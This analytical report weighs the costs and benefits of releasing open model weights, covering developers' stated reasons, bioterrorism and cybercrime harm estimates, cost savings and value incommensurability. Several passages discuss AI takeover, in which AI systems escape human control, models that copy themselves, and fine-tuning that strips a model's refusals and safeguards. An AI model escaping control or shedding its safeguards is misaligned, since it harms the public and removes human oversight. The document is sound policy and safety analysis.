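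In its 2025 report on Gemma 3, Google promised to share models only when it was confident that the benefits significantly outweighed the foreseeable risks. As written, this rule is stricter than only requiring benefits to exceed risks. Google tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards with multiple-choice questions and found that knowledge to be low. The report doesn't quantify the benefits or explain how large a margin counts as significant.

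Wallace and colleagues also criticise the first Gemma report for testing only the model that Google released. A low score on a knowledge test is somewhat reassuring, because fine-tuning removes refusals more easily than it adds expertise. But a model with a browser can look up information it lacks, and much of the biological improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and training it to browse.

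### What the companies stood to gain

Releasing a model's weights can be good business. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time, according to OpenAI's model card. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, excluding salaries and earlier research. This is a small sum for OpenAI, and the release could attract developers who later pay for OpenAI's stronger hosted models.

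OpenAI mentioned this interest briefly. It described the open models as complementing its hosted ones, and recommended the paid service to anyone who wanted to work with images or use built-in tools. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that the release would let OpenAI stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used that phrase about the company's closed approach.

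Zuckerberg was more candid in 2024, when he wrote that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its business as it would a competitor's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's technology the way Meta depends on Apple's rules for phone apps, and he expected outsiders to improve Llama for free. Cheaper AI from any source can help a company that sells advertising make better products. In its reports on Gemma, Google says much less about what it gains, although it too sells access to stronger closed models.

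A commercial motive doesn't make the claimed public benefits false. It does mean that a decision to release is weak evidence that the benefits exceed the harms. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses a private developer's aim roughly as follows:

**Developer's gain = profit − (share of the harm it bears × total harm)**

This sum leaves out most of the harm to strangers, as it did in the Stable Diffusion example. It also leaves out most of the benefit to strangers, because a clinic that uses a free model pays the developer nothing. Commercial interest can therefore lead to too much openness or too little. A company that followed the formula might publish a harmful model to win customers, or withhold a beneficial one to protect its sales.

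### Whether any of these is a net assessment

The table compares the three developers' published reasons. The Meta column combines documents from 2024 and 2025, and Meta's limits did not exist when it released Llama 3.1.

| | OpenAI: gpt-oss | Meta: Llama | Google: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative considered for risk | Tools available in 2021, o3 and, in biology, other open models | What people can find on the internet | Larger models already available |
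| Alternative considered for benefit | None worked out | Closed models from other companies | None worked out |
| Benefits counted | Research, lower cost, local control, American influence | Lower cost, adaptation, privacy, scrutiny, spread of power | Research, auditing, new products |
| Numbers | Many for risk and ability, none for benefit to users | Half the running cost of a closed model; trials of misuse | Many for ability and safety, none for benefit to users |
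| Commercial interest disclosed | Briefly | At length | Hardly at all |
| What would have stopped release | Reaching High without adequate safeguards | From 2025, significant help towards a catastrophic attack | From 2025, doubt that benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks |

OpenAI, Meta and Google each compare the risk of release with some existing source of danger. None of them makes a net assessment, because none compares the whole benefit with the same alternative or puts benefit and harm on a common scale. OpenAI has the best evidence on risk, but it concerns what a model can do rather than how often people would misuse it. Meta has the only figure for an added benefit. Google concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is the kind of conclusion a net assessment is meant to provide, but leaves out the calculation.

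OpenAI also did not analyse the obvious alternative of offering gpt-oss only through its own servers, perhaps free to clinics and researchers. Comparing gpt-oss with Kimi K2 can't show whether the extra benefits of open weights over that option were worth the added risk.

### Benefits that nobody can list in advance

Developers can reasonably reply that much of the value of an open technology comes from people its inventor has never heard of. When Google published BERT in 2018, it could not have named the thousands of researchers and companies that would adapt it, or predicted what they would do with it. A rule that counts only the benefits a developer can list in advance would be biased against openness, because a few experts can imagine the main kinds of attack more easily than every useful product.

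This is a strong argument against demanding a complete list, but a weaker one against making an estimate. Insurers estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. A developer could look at what people did with its last open model, ask a sample of them what they would have used otherwise, and assume that the next release will have similar results. OpenAI had not published a language model's weights for six years, but it could have studied users of Llama or DeepSeek.

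OpenAI could also have tested benefits the way it tested risks. Wallace and colleagues didn't know who future attackers would be, so they simulated a capable one and measured what it could achieve. OpenAI, which already had partners trying out gpt-oss, could have given the weights to a few hospitals and small companies, given similar organizations hosted access to the same model, and compared the results after a month. Such a trial would miss the most surprising uses, but the simulated attacker has the same limitation for misuses.

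Sometimes a developer only needs to work out how large the benefit of a release would have to be, without estimating the actual benefit. Suppose a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The expected cost is $20 million, so the added benefit would have to be larger than that. The probability is invented, and the example ignores smaller harms.

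**1/10,000 × $200 billion = $20 million**

With 10 million users, the release would break even if open weights were worth an extra $2 to each of them. Few people would need a list of uses to believe that. If the added chance of disaster were 1 in 100, open weights would have to be worth an extra $200 to each user, and a vague hope of unforeseen uses would no longer be enough. The reply therefore works best for models that add very little risk, and OpenAI believed gpt-oss was one of them. But OpenAI published test scores rather than a probability of disaster, so outsiders cannot work out how much benefit gpt-oss needed to bring.

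## An estimate that sets bioweapon deaths against the risk of AI takeover

Two months before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the effects of releasing open models that could give amateurs substantial help in making a bioweapon. He estimated that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. He thought it would probably still do more good than harm, because it might reduce the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and could kill most or all people.

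Greenblatt was responding to Anthropic's recent release of Claude Opus 4, a hosted model. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies to reach the same level soon, and asked what would happen if someone published the weights of such a model. The question has since become more pressing. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the best open models were perhaps three to five months behind the best closed ones, and Semafor reported that safety advocates worried open models could help terrorists develop bioweapons.

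### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Greenblatt compares open release with a world in which nobody publishes the weights of such models and the hosted ones have good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths in his estimate come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

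**0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 expected deaths a year**

That is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000, the rise would have to be about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people, or both numbers would have to be somewhat higher. Greenblatt describes the harm as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the average, and says one widely reported attack could inspire others. If the rise is 0.13 points, and nine in ten of the added pandemics kill 30 million people while the tenth kills 500 million, the average toll is 77 million, which gives about 100,000 expected deaths a year. His total is therefore possible, but nearly two-thirds of the deaths in this example come from pandemics far worse than the one he describes.

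In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) made a more detailed estimate for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. He considered only lone attackers and very small groups. His model multiplies the number of people at each level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try, the chance of an epidemic and the number of people it would kill. In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year.

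This is about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure, but the gap narrows when Righetti's estimate is converted to an average, which is what a net assessment should use. Righetti's 12,000 is the difference between two middle estimates, the higher of which is 14,000, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000. The average of such a lopsided range is far above the middle. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the average increase is about 50,000.

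*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

| Estimate | Event | Rise in yearly chance | Average toll needed for 100,000 extra deaths a year |
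|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Pandemic like COVID-19 | Somewhat over 0.1 points | Up to 100 million |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.85 points | 12 million |
| Expert survey | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 1.2 points | 8 million |

Righetti's central figure for the toll is only 2.5 million, partly because he counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths.

All these estimates assume that AI gives amateurs real help in the laboratory, but a trial of models from mid-2025 found no such benefit. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% finished the three main tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models, a difference that could easily be chance.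 Forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. After learning the result, they lowered their median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

### Putting a price on the deaths

To compare the deaths with economic benefits, Greenblatt valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. That makes the harm $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to economic output, on top of what the same models would add as hosted services. He doubted that they would. Unlike the companies that published gpt-oss, Llama and Gemma, he measured benefits and harms against the same alternative.

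His upper price is close to the value of a statistical life that US agencies use, which measures how much people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that price, 100,000 deaths cost $1.42 trillion.

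But a pandemic would kill people everywhere, and poorer people can pay less for safety. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) calculated that the average value of a statistical life was $107,000 in lower-income countries and $6.4 million in upper-income ones. At those values, the same 100,000 deaths would cost about $11 billion in the first group and $640 billion in the second. A government might well refuse to count a poor person's death as a sixtieth of a rich person's. It could use one value for everyone, but that value would no longer measure what each person would pay for safety.

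Estimates with similar dollar totals can differ on the number of deaths if they value each death differently. Righetti also arrives at about $100 billion a year, because he values each of the 12,000 deaths he estimates at roughly $8 million. From the dollar totals alone, he would seem to agree with the low end of Greenblatt's range.

### The case for accepting the deaths

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. He thinks open weights could lower the takeover risk by letting safety researchers outside the AI companies study and alter the models freely, and by showing the public and governments how capable AI has become. That awareness might make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help.

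With a world population of 8.23 billion, the break-even point is:

**100,000 ÷ 8.23 billion ≈ 0.0012%**

If a takeover would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 0.0012 percentage points, from 30% to 29.9988%, would save as many people in expectation as a year of added bioterrorism would kill. Greenblatt's own figures imply that a takeover would kill at most about two-thirds of humanity on average, so the cut would have to be at least 0.0018 points. If the dangerous models circulated for five years before defences caught up, the cut would have to be about 0.009 points, which is still tiny.

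This comparison doesn't need a price per life, because there are lives on both sides. It also leaves out future generations. Including them would make the break-even far smaller, but Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that such reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so they think democratic governments can't base policy on it. They also argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on it.

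Greenblatt's argument can justify too much even if it ignores future generations. If cutting takeover risk by 0.0012 percentage points offsets 100,000 deaths, then cutting it by 0.12 points offsets 10 million, and nobody can measure the difference between a risk of 30% and one of 29.88%.

### How well the argument holds up

A low break-even point doesn't show that the benefit exceeds it. Nobody has measured how open weights affect takeover risk, and they might increase it. Greenblatt thinks open weights help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. He also speculates that they could slow AI development by reducing the biggest companies' revenue. He says he doesn't fully justify his conclusion.

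Suppose that release will either lower or raise the takeover risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the chance that it lowers the risk is 60%, release cuts the risk by 0.002 points on average, which is equivalent to saving about 165,000 lives, and it looks better than withholding. At 55%, the average cut is 0.001 points, or about 82,000 lives, and release looks worse. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate this chance precisely enough to tell 60% from 55%.

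The bioterrorism estimate is also a guess, but there is little doubt that helping amateurs make bioweapons would increase deaths. These deaths could also come much sooner than a takeover. They would not come steadily, though, so ten years without any would be weak evidence that Greenblatt's figure was too high, as with laboratory accidents.

The trade is fairer in one respect than the release of Stable Diffusion, because everyone alive would benefit from a lower risk of takeover. On Greenblatt's figures, release would add about 1 in 82,000 to the average person's chance of dying in a pandemic each year. If it reduced that person's chance of dying in a takeover by more than this, they would have a reason to accept it. But the pandemic risk would probably be higher for people with poor health care, and a developer could publish the weights without asking them.

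Greenblatt accepts that open weights would offer much less benefit if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. In an invented example, open weights would lower the takeover risk by 0.003 points, and good access for vetted researchers would lower it by 0.002. Publishing the weights would then add only 0.001 points to the reduction, which is below the break-even point. But vetted access would do less for public awareness, and it helps only if companies provide it.

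Governments could also spend money to lower the takeover risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even without counting future generations. If that money could pay for the same safety research, spending it would be much better than accepting 100,000 deaths.

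To reduce the deaths, Greenblatt wants developers of open models to remove dangerous virology from the training data, which he guesses could cut the risk by a factor of two or three. OpenAI halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, which seems to have made little difference, so his guess may be optimistic. He also wants companies that make DNA to order to screen the orders and check who their customers are. He thinks this could eliminate most of the risk from models at this level, though not from models that can help develop new bioweapons. A government that required such screening before open weights were released could get their research benefits with far fewer deaths.

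### Where Greenblatt draws the line

Greenblatt refuses to campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thinks a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He makes an exception for a decision by an impartial and legitimate third party, such as an informed, representative citizens' assembly.

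He also advises people who worry about takeover not to campaign against release at this level. Open models are popular, and he thinks opposing them would be politically damaging. He would rather they press companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about what their models can do. He sees little merit in some opponents' argument that resisting early releases would set a precedent for more dangerous ones.

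He expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy themselves and keep operating without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up bioweapons research, but thinks publishing them would probably be harmful too. He also opposes releases that reveal major technical advances other leading developers don't know about. He might accept much more capable open models if researchers had largely solved the problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

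### When there is no common unit

Greenblatt could compare the lives at stake on each side by counting them. But people who defend open weights also value knowledge, the liberty to use a technology without permission, and the spread of power beyond a few companies, and there is no natural way to convert these into numbers of deaths.

Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable when no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable only if no positive comparison holds between them, such as one being better or both being equally good. Incommensurable things can therefore still be comparable. No unit measures both justice and mercy, but a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy in not writing a ticket. In an earlier *Introduction* to the subject, Chang points out that one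 option can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units".

Every comparison also needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is better than another. A health ministry might judge a release by the deaths it causes over five years, while a civil liberties group might judge it by how much it frees people from control. They could agree on all the facts, reach opposite answers and both be right. A government that wants one answer has to name one covering consideration, perhaps the long-term good of the public, and then argue about how much each value contributes to it.

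Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, used "incommensurable" to mean that two things can't be compared at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts his example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more successful legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

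The same test works for model weights. Suppose a panel can't choose between publishing a model, which gives people more liberty, and hosting it, which leads to fewer deaths. A new safeguard then reduces the expected deaths from publishing by one. If the panel still can't choose, the two options weren't exactly equal before, because the safeguard should have made publishing the better one. It was therefore inaccurate to describe the choice as having a net value of zero.

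Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Chang thinks the options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, but it seems wrong to call them equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and Chang doubts that improving the sculptor in small steps would suddenly make comparison impossible. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in these cases, much as "bald" is. Others think one option is better but people don't know enough to tell which.

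Whoever is right, large differences can still settle a choice. Chang notes that an outstanding example of one value can usually be compared with a trivial example of another. For instance, releasing weights is plainly worse than hosted access if it adds 10 million expected deaths and a little convenience, and plausibly better if it adds one expected death and lets millions of people escape censorship. Between these extremes, a precise net value can be misleading, even if it comes from multi-criteria scoring.

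### Pricing, ranking, constraints and deliberation

A government could put a price on liberty and power anyway. Prices show people what they are giving up, and using the same prices for every decision makes policy more consistent. But Chang thinks that if values are incommensurable, cost-benefit analysis is at best a crude heuristic. She also reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that no monetary scale can precisely measure civil rights. Raz goes further. He thinks it is insulting to offer someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, because refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion. People may feel the same about being paid to give up a freedom.

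Officials can also choose a dollar value for a life that suits the policy they want. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that, in some of its calculations, valued a child's life at $26 million, twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, saying that the evidence was thin and that the doubling could appear to inflate the benefits of regulation (Federal Register, 2026).

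Leaving out the dollar value of lives can also bias a decision. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on lives saved when it sets rules for two air pollutants, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency called its past valuations too uncertain. If it still counts industry's costs in dollars, officials may in practice treat the lives as worth nothing.

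Ranking the values avoids having to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another. In what the philosopher James Griffin calls trumping, any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A single expected death would then rule out a release, and probably most hosted services too, if lives trump liberty, while even 100,000 deaths a year wouldn't matter if liberty trumps lives. In Griffin's milder version, enough of one value can outrank any further amount of another. A government might decide that once people have a good choice of open models, more choice can't justify more deaths. That is more sensible, but somebody still has to decide how much choice is enough. Ranking lives first also doesn't settle Greenblatt's question, because lives are at stake on both sides.

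A side constraint forbids an act even when it would lead to a better result overall. Such a constraint might forbid developers to give the public substantial help with mass murder, even if that help would save more people later. Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, offers some support for this approach. She imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, and thinks they should ask what they owe to each person instead of comparing what the two are worth. A developer could likewise ask what it owes to the people a terrorist might kill. But a constraint against any risk of helping a killer would rule out biology textbooks, and a constraint against large risks requires someone to decide what counts as large. If Greenblatt is right about takeover, obeying the constraint would also cause more deaths than it prevented.

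Public deliberation would give the choice to people who have to live with the risk, as Selgelid wanted for virus research. A citizens' assembly could consider liberty and deaths together without converting either into money. But it couldn't supply the missing evidence on takeover. An assembly in one country would also be accepting a pandemic risk for all the others. Nor would a vote make incomparable options comparable. On Chang's view, nobody can justify choosing one incomparable option over another. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other, which would let the assembly choose either option.

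That freedom can leave people worse off when they face the choice repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who leaves a career in music for law, then returns to a slightly worse career in music than the first, with a good enough reason for each move. A government that judged releases one at a time could similarly accept more deaths without ending up with more liberty. Broome thinks people may change course if they disown the earlier choice, but a government that disowns a release still can't recall the weights. An assembly would therefore do better to settle a policy for a series of releases than to vote on each one separately.

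## Putting cyber harm and cost savings into dollars

Stolen money and computing bills are already in dollars, unlike liberty, which has no market price. Cybercrime and the cost of running AI therefore suit a monetised cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on every effect of a decision and adds up the prices. The analyst still has to measure every gain and loss against the same alternative and over the same period.

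One recent estimate is that publishing the weights of a very capable model would add $136 billion a year of cybercrime. Another is that businesses could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models. These figures measure such different things that the $111 billion difference between them is meaningless as an estimate of what openness costs the world each year.

### The $500 billion baseline

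Published estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, compared 27 estimates for GovAI, 20 of which they derived themselves from other people's data. The highest come from economic models that RAND, a US research institute, published in 2018. One gives $10.1 trillion because it counts everything a company owns, including a cornfield in RAND's own example, as exposed to attack. At the low end, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but most victims never report.

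Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose $200 billion of this, businesses and public bodies lose another $200 billion, and the remaining $100 billion is spending on security. The business figure starts from a British government survey in which 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered actual damage, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That works out at about $727 for every business in the survey, including those that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues then scale it up:

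**$727 × 3 × 1.43 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion**

Multiplying by 3 accounts for incidents other than the worst one, multiplying by 1.8 adds the public sector, and multiplying by 32 scales the British economy up to the world's. The result, rounded, is $200 billion. The factor of 3 is a guess. Businesses that noticed attacks had about 20 a year on average, so the total could range from $60 billion, if only the worst attack cost anything, to about $1.2 trillion, if every attack cost as much as the worst.

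The $500 billion figure covers the money criminals take and the costs of cleanup and prevention. It leaves out stolen designs, lost customers and damage to national security. It is accurate enough to serve as the order-of-magnitude guide that Lukosiute and colleagues intend.

With a baseline this large, an increase of only 0.2% is $1 billion a year, but existing data on cybercrime are too patchy to show how much AI has added. The forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* points out that a rule based only on harm might ban ordinary improvements to software, because if cybercrime costs over $1 trillion a year, anything that makes attackers 1% more productive does more than $10 billion of harm.

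### From attacks to dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used the $500 billion baseline to estimate how much cybercrime a single AI model could add. AI companies define dangerous abilities in different ways, and the paper tries to put their definitions on a common scale. It uses this formula:

**Expected yearly harm = number of attacks × chance of success × loss per success**

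Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a small example for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and do $800,000 of damage per success, they cause about $102 million of harm a year.

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimated how much AI would add to each. The table shows four of the ten.

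| Type of attack | Attacks a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Yearly loss | Extra attacks with AI | Success rate of extra attacks | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
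| Attacks through a software supplier | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.2 billion |
| **All ten types** | | | | **$500 billion** | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The estimate of added losses assumes that anyone can use a hosted model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations. In the estimate for phishing, AI adds 16 million attempts, 12% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000, for a total of $19.2 billion.

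Few of these inputs were measured. Anterola and colleagues describe them as their own illustrative assumptions, and they chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate for ransomware does come from a test, in which Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. But Anterola and colleagues got 8.4% when they multiplied together Barrett and colleagues' success rates for each stage of an attack. Using that figure for attacks on large companies would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

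Most of the total doesn't depend on the test. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, almost all of it through phishing, fraud and other common crimes.

Some rows also look much too large. Anterola and colleagues attribute $155 billion a year to ransomware, including attacks on smaller firms. Barrett and colleagues cite $813 million in ransom payments in 2024, as counted by the cryptocurrency-tracking company Chainalysis. In their example, a successful attack causes damage worth about five times the ransom, which would imply about $4 billion of damage a year. Chainalysis can't see every payment, and large companies may lose more per dollar of ransom, but these would have to explain a nearly fortyfold gap.

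Other assumptions make the total too small. The calculation counts only extra attacks, so it assumes that existing criminals get no better. If their success rate at phishing also rose from 10% to 12%, that would add $16 billion.

The calculation also assumes that AI gives defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this matters most for common crimes, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

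### The factor for open weights

Anterola and colleagues compare ways of releasing a model by multiplying the added harm by a factor for how easily criminals can access the model. The factor is 1 for public hosted access. The last column shows how the result changes as the baseline varies from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Access | Factor | Added harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
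| Public hosted access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Hosted access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for filtered access falls from 0.60 for the least skilled attackers to 0.45 for the most skilled. For vetted access it rises from 0.001 to 0.09, since a government's hackers can pose as a respectable customer more easily than a petty fraudster can. The factor for open weights is 2 at every skill level. Anterola and colleagues reason that people who hold the weights can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. That is a good reason for a factor above 1, but nobody has measured the factor. Relative to public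 hosted access, the marginal risk of open weights is $67.9 billion a year if the factor is 2 and $6.8 billion if it is 1.1.

Anterola and colleagues also calculated how far a developer would have to restrict access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year:

**$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%**

Criminals' effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public hosted access would give them. Open weights would give them 200%, or about 136 times the limit. Even with the lowest baseline, open weights would be at 27 times the limit.

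The $1 billion limit comes from SB 53, a California law that defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could do that much damage. Anterola and colleagues' modeled total consists mostly of small frauds spread over a year, so a total above $1 billion doesn't mean that an AI model poses a catastrophic risk under the law. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion figure only for scale.

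They also say their proposed limit, which would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack, is "not a standalone release rule". They would keep the limit even if their dollar figures turned out to be wrong. They want auditors to replace the assumed factors with measurements, such as how often criminals get through identity checks.

### A separate estimate for computer worms

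Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, looked more closely at worms, a rare kind of attack in which a program spreads from computer to computer by itself. Some worms also destroy data. In 2017, the WannaCry worm did roughly $1 billion of damage and the NotPetya worm did roughly $10 billion. Both used attack tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

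Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write tools of that quality in three months, expected damage from worms would rise by about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, assuming open weights without safeguards. Anterola and colleagues' four rows for the most sophisticated attacks add only about $0.5 billion, even after doubling for open weights. The two estimates therefore differ on how much damage a very capable model would add through rare, severe attacks.

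Halstead and Righetti also compared release policies, which makes their work more useful for a net assessment. They surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and forecasters before Mythos Preview existed. The typical respondent thought that either offering hosted access with safeguards or giving defenders the model four months before an open release would be safer than releasing the weights immediately. Respondents disagreed widely about how much safer these policies would be, and Halstead and Righetti concluded that the best policy was unclear.

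The effect of a release on cyber harm may change over time, which makes it harder to estimate. AI can help attackers exploit software flaws and help companies write fixes, but it does less to get users to install those fixes. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the danger to rise for two weeks to three months after a release. After that, the danger could rise or fall, because software companies can use the same AI to find flaws before they ship a product. An estimate that covered only the first three months could make a release look harmful even if it did more good than harm over two years.

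### What users could save

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated how much businesses could save by switching from closed to open models. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account and handles just under 1% of the market. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about a word long. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

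For each closed model in use in a given week, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a standard test. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67% on the science test, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored 75%. They then calculated what customers would have saved if all of them had switched. The saving was between 57% and 80% of total spending, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement, with a middle value of 70.6%. They applied this to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

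**70.6% × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion**

Other estimates of the market's size and the savings give a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. MIT Sloan reports the result as about $25 billion a year.

Customers did not actually save this money. The cheaper models were already public, but most customers did not use them. Nagle and Yue suggest several explanations: standard tests may miss qualities that matter in practice, switching takes work, and customers can hold a large supplier responsible if something goes wrong. They also met managers who wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Publishing another open model would do little to change any of this. And a bank that pays extra for a supplier it can sue would lose that protection by switching, so the money it saved would overstate its benefit.

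Nagle and Yue also calculated what open models were already saving people. If open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. This saving is the better measure of the benefit of past releases, and it is at least 20 times smaller than the headline figure. But the estimate covers only use through paid services, so it leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own computers.

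Estimates of cost savings depend heavily on what people would do without the software. In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, but that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own. If the software vanished, companies would probably share or buy replacements rather than each write their own, so its value to them is likely to be well below $8.8 trillion.

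*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so it turned to older kinds of openness. It cites one study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' GDP in the long run. That figure is a poor guide to the value of open model weights, because programmers can't read and correct weights line by line as they can open-source software.

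*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates what openness is worth to the companies that own models. It finds that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs, so owners must be counting on later gains. This helps explain why companies publish weights but doesn't measure the benefit to the public.

### Why the savings can't offset the harm yet

The $24.8 billion covers the whole market and every open model in it, while the $135.8 billion is for one model. The figures also involve different generations of models, since the open models of summer 2025 were far less capable than Mythos Preview. Adding up the harm from each model wouldn't give a figure for the whole market either. If five developers published models as capable as Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues' method would put the added harm at $679 billion, more than the harm from all present cybercrime,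 even though most criminals would need only one of the five.

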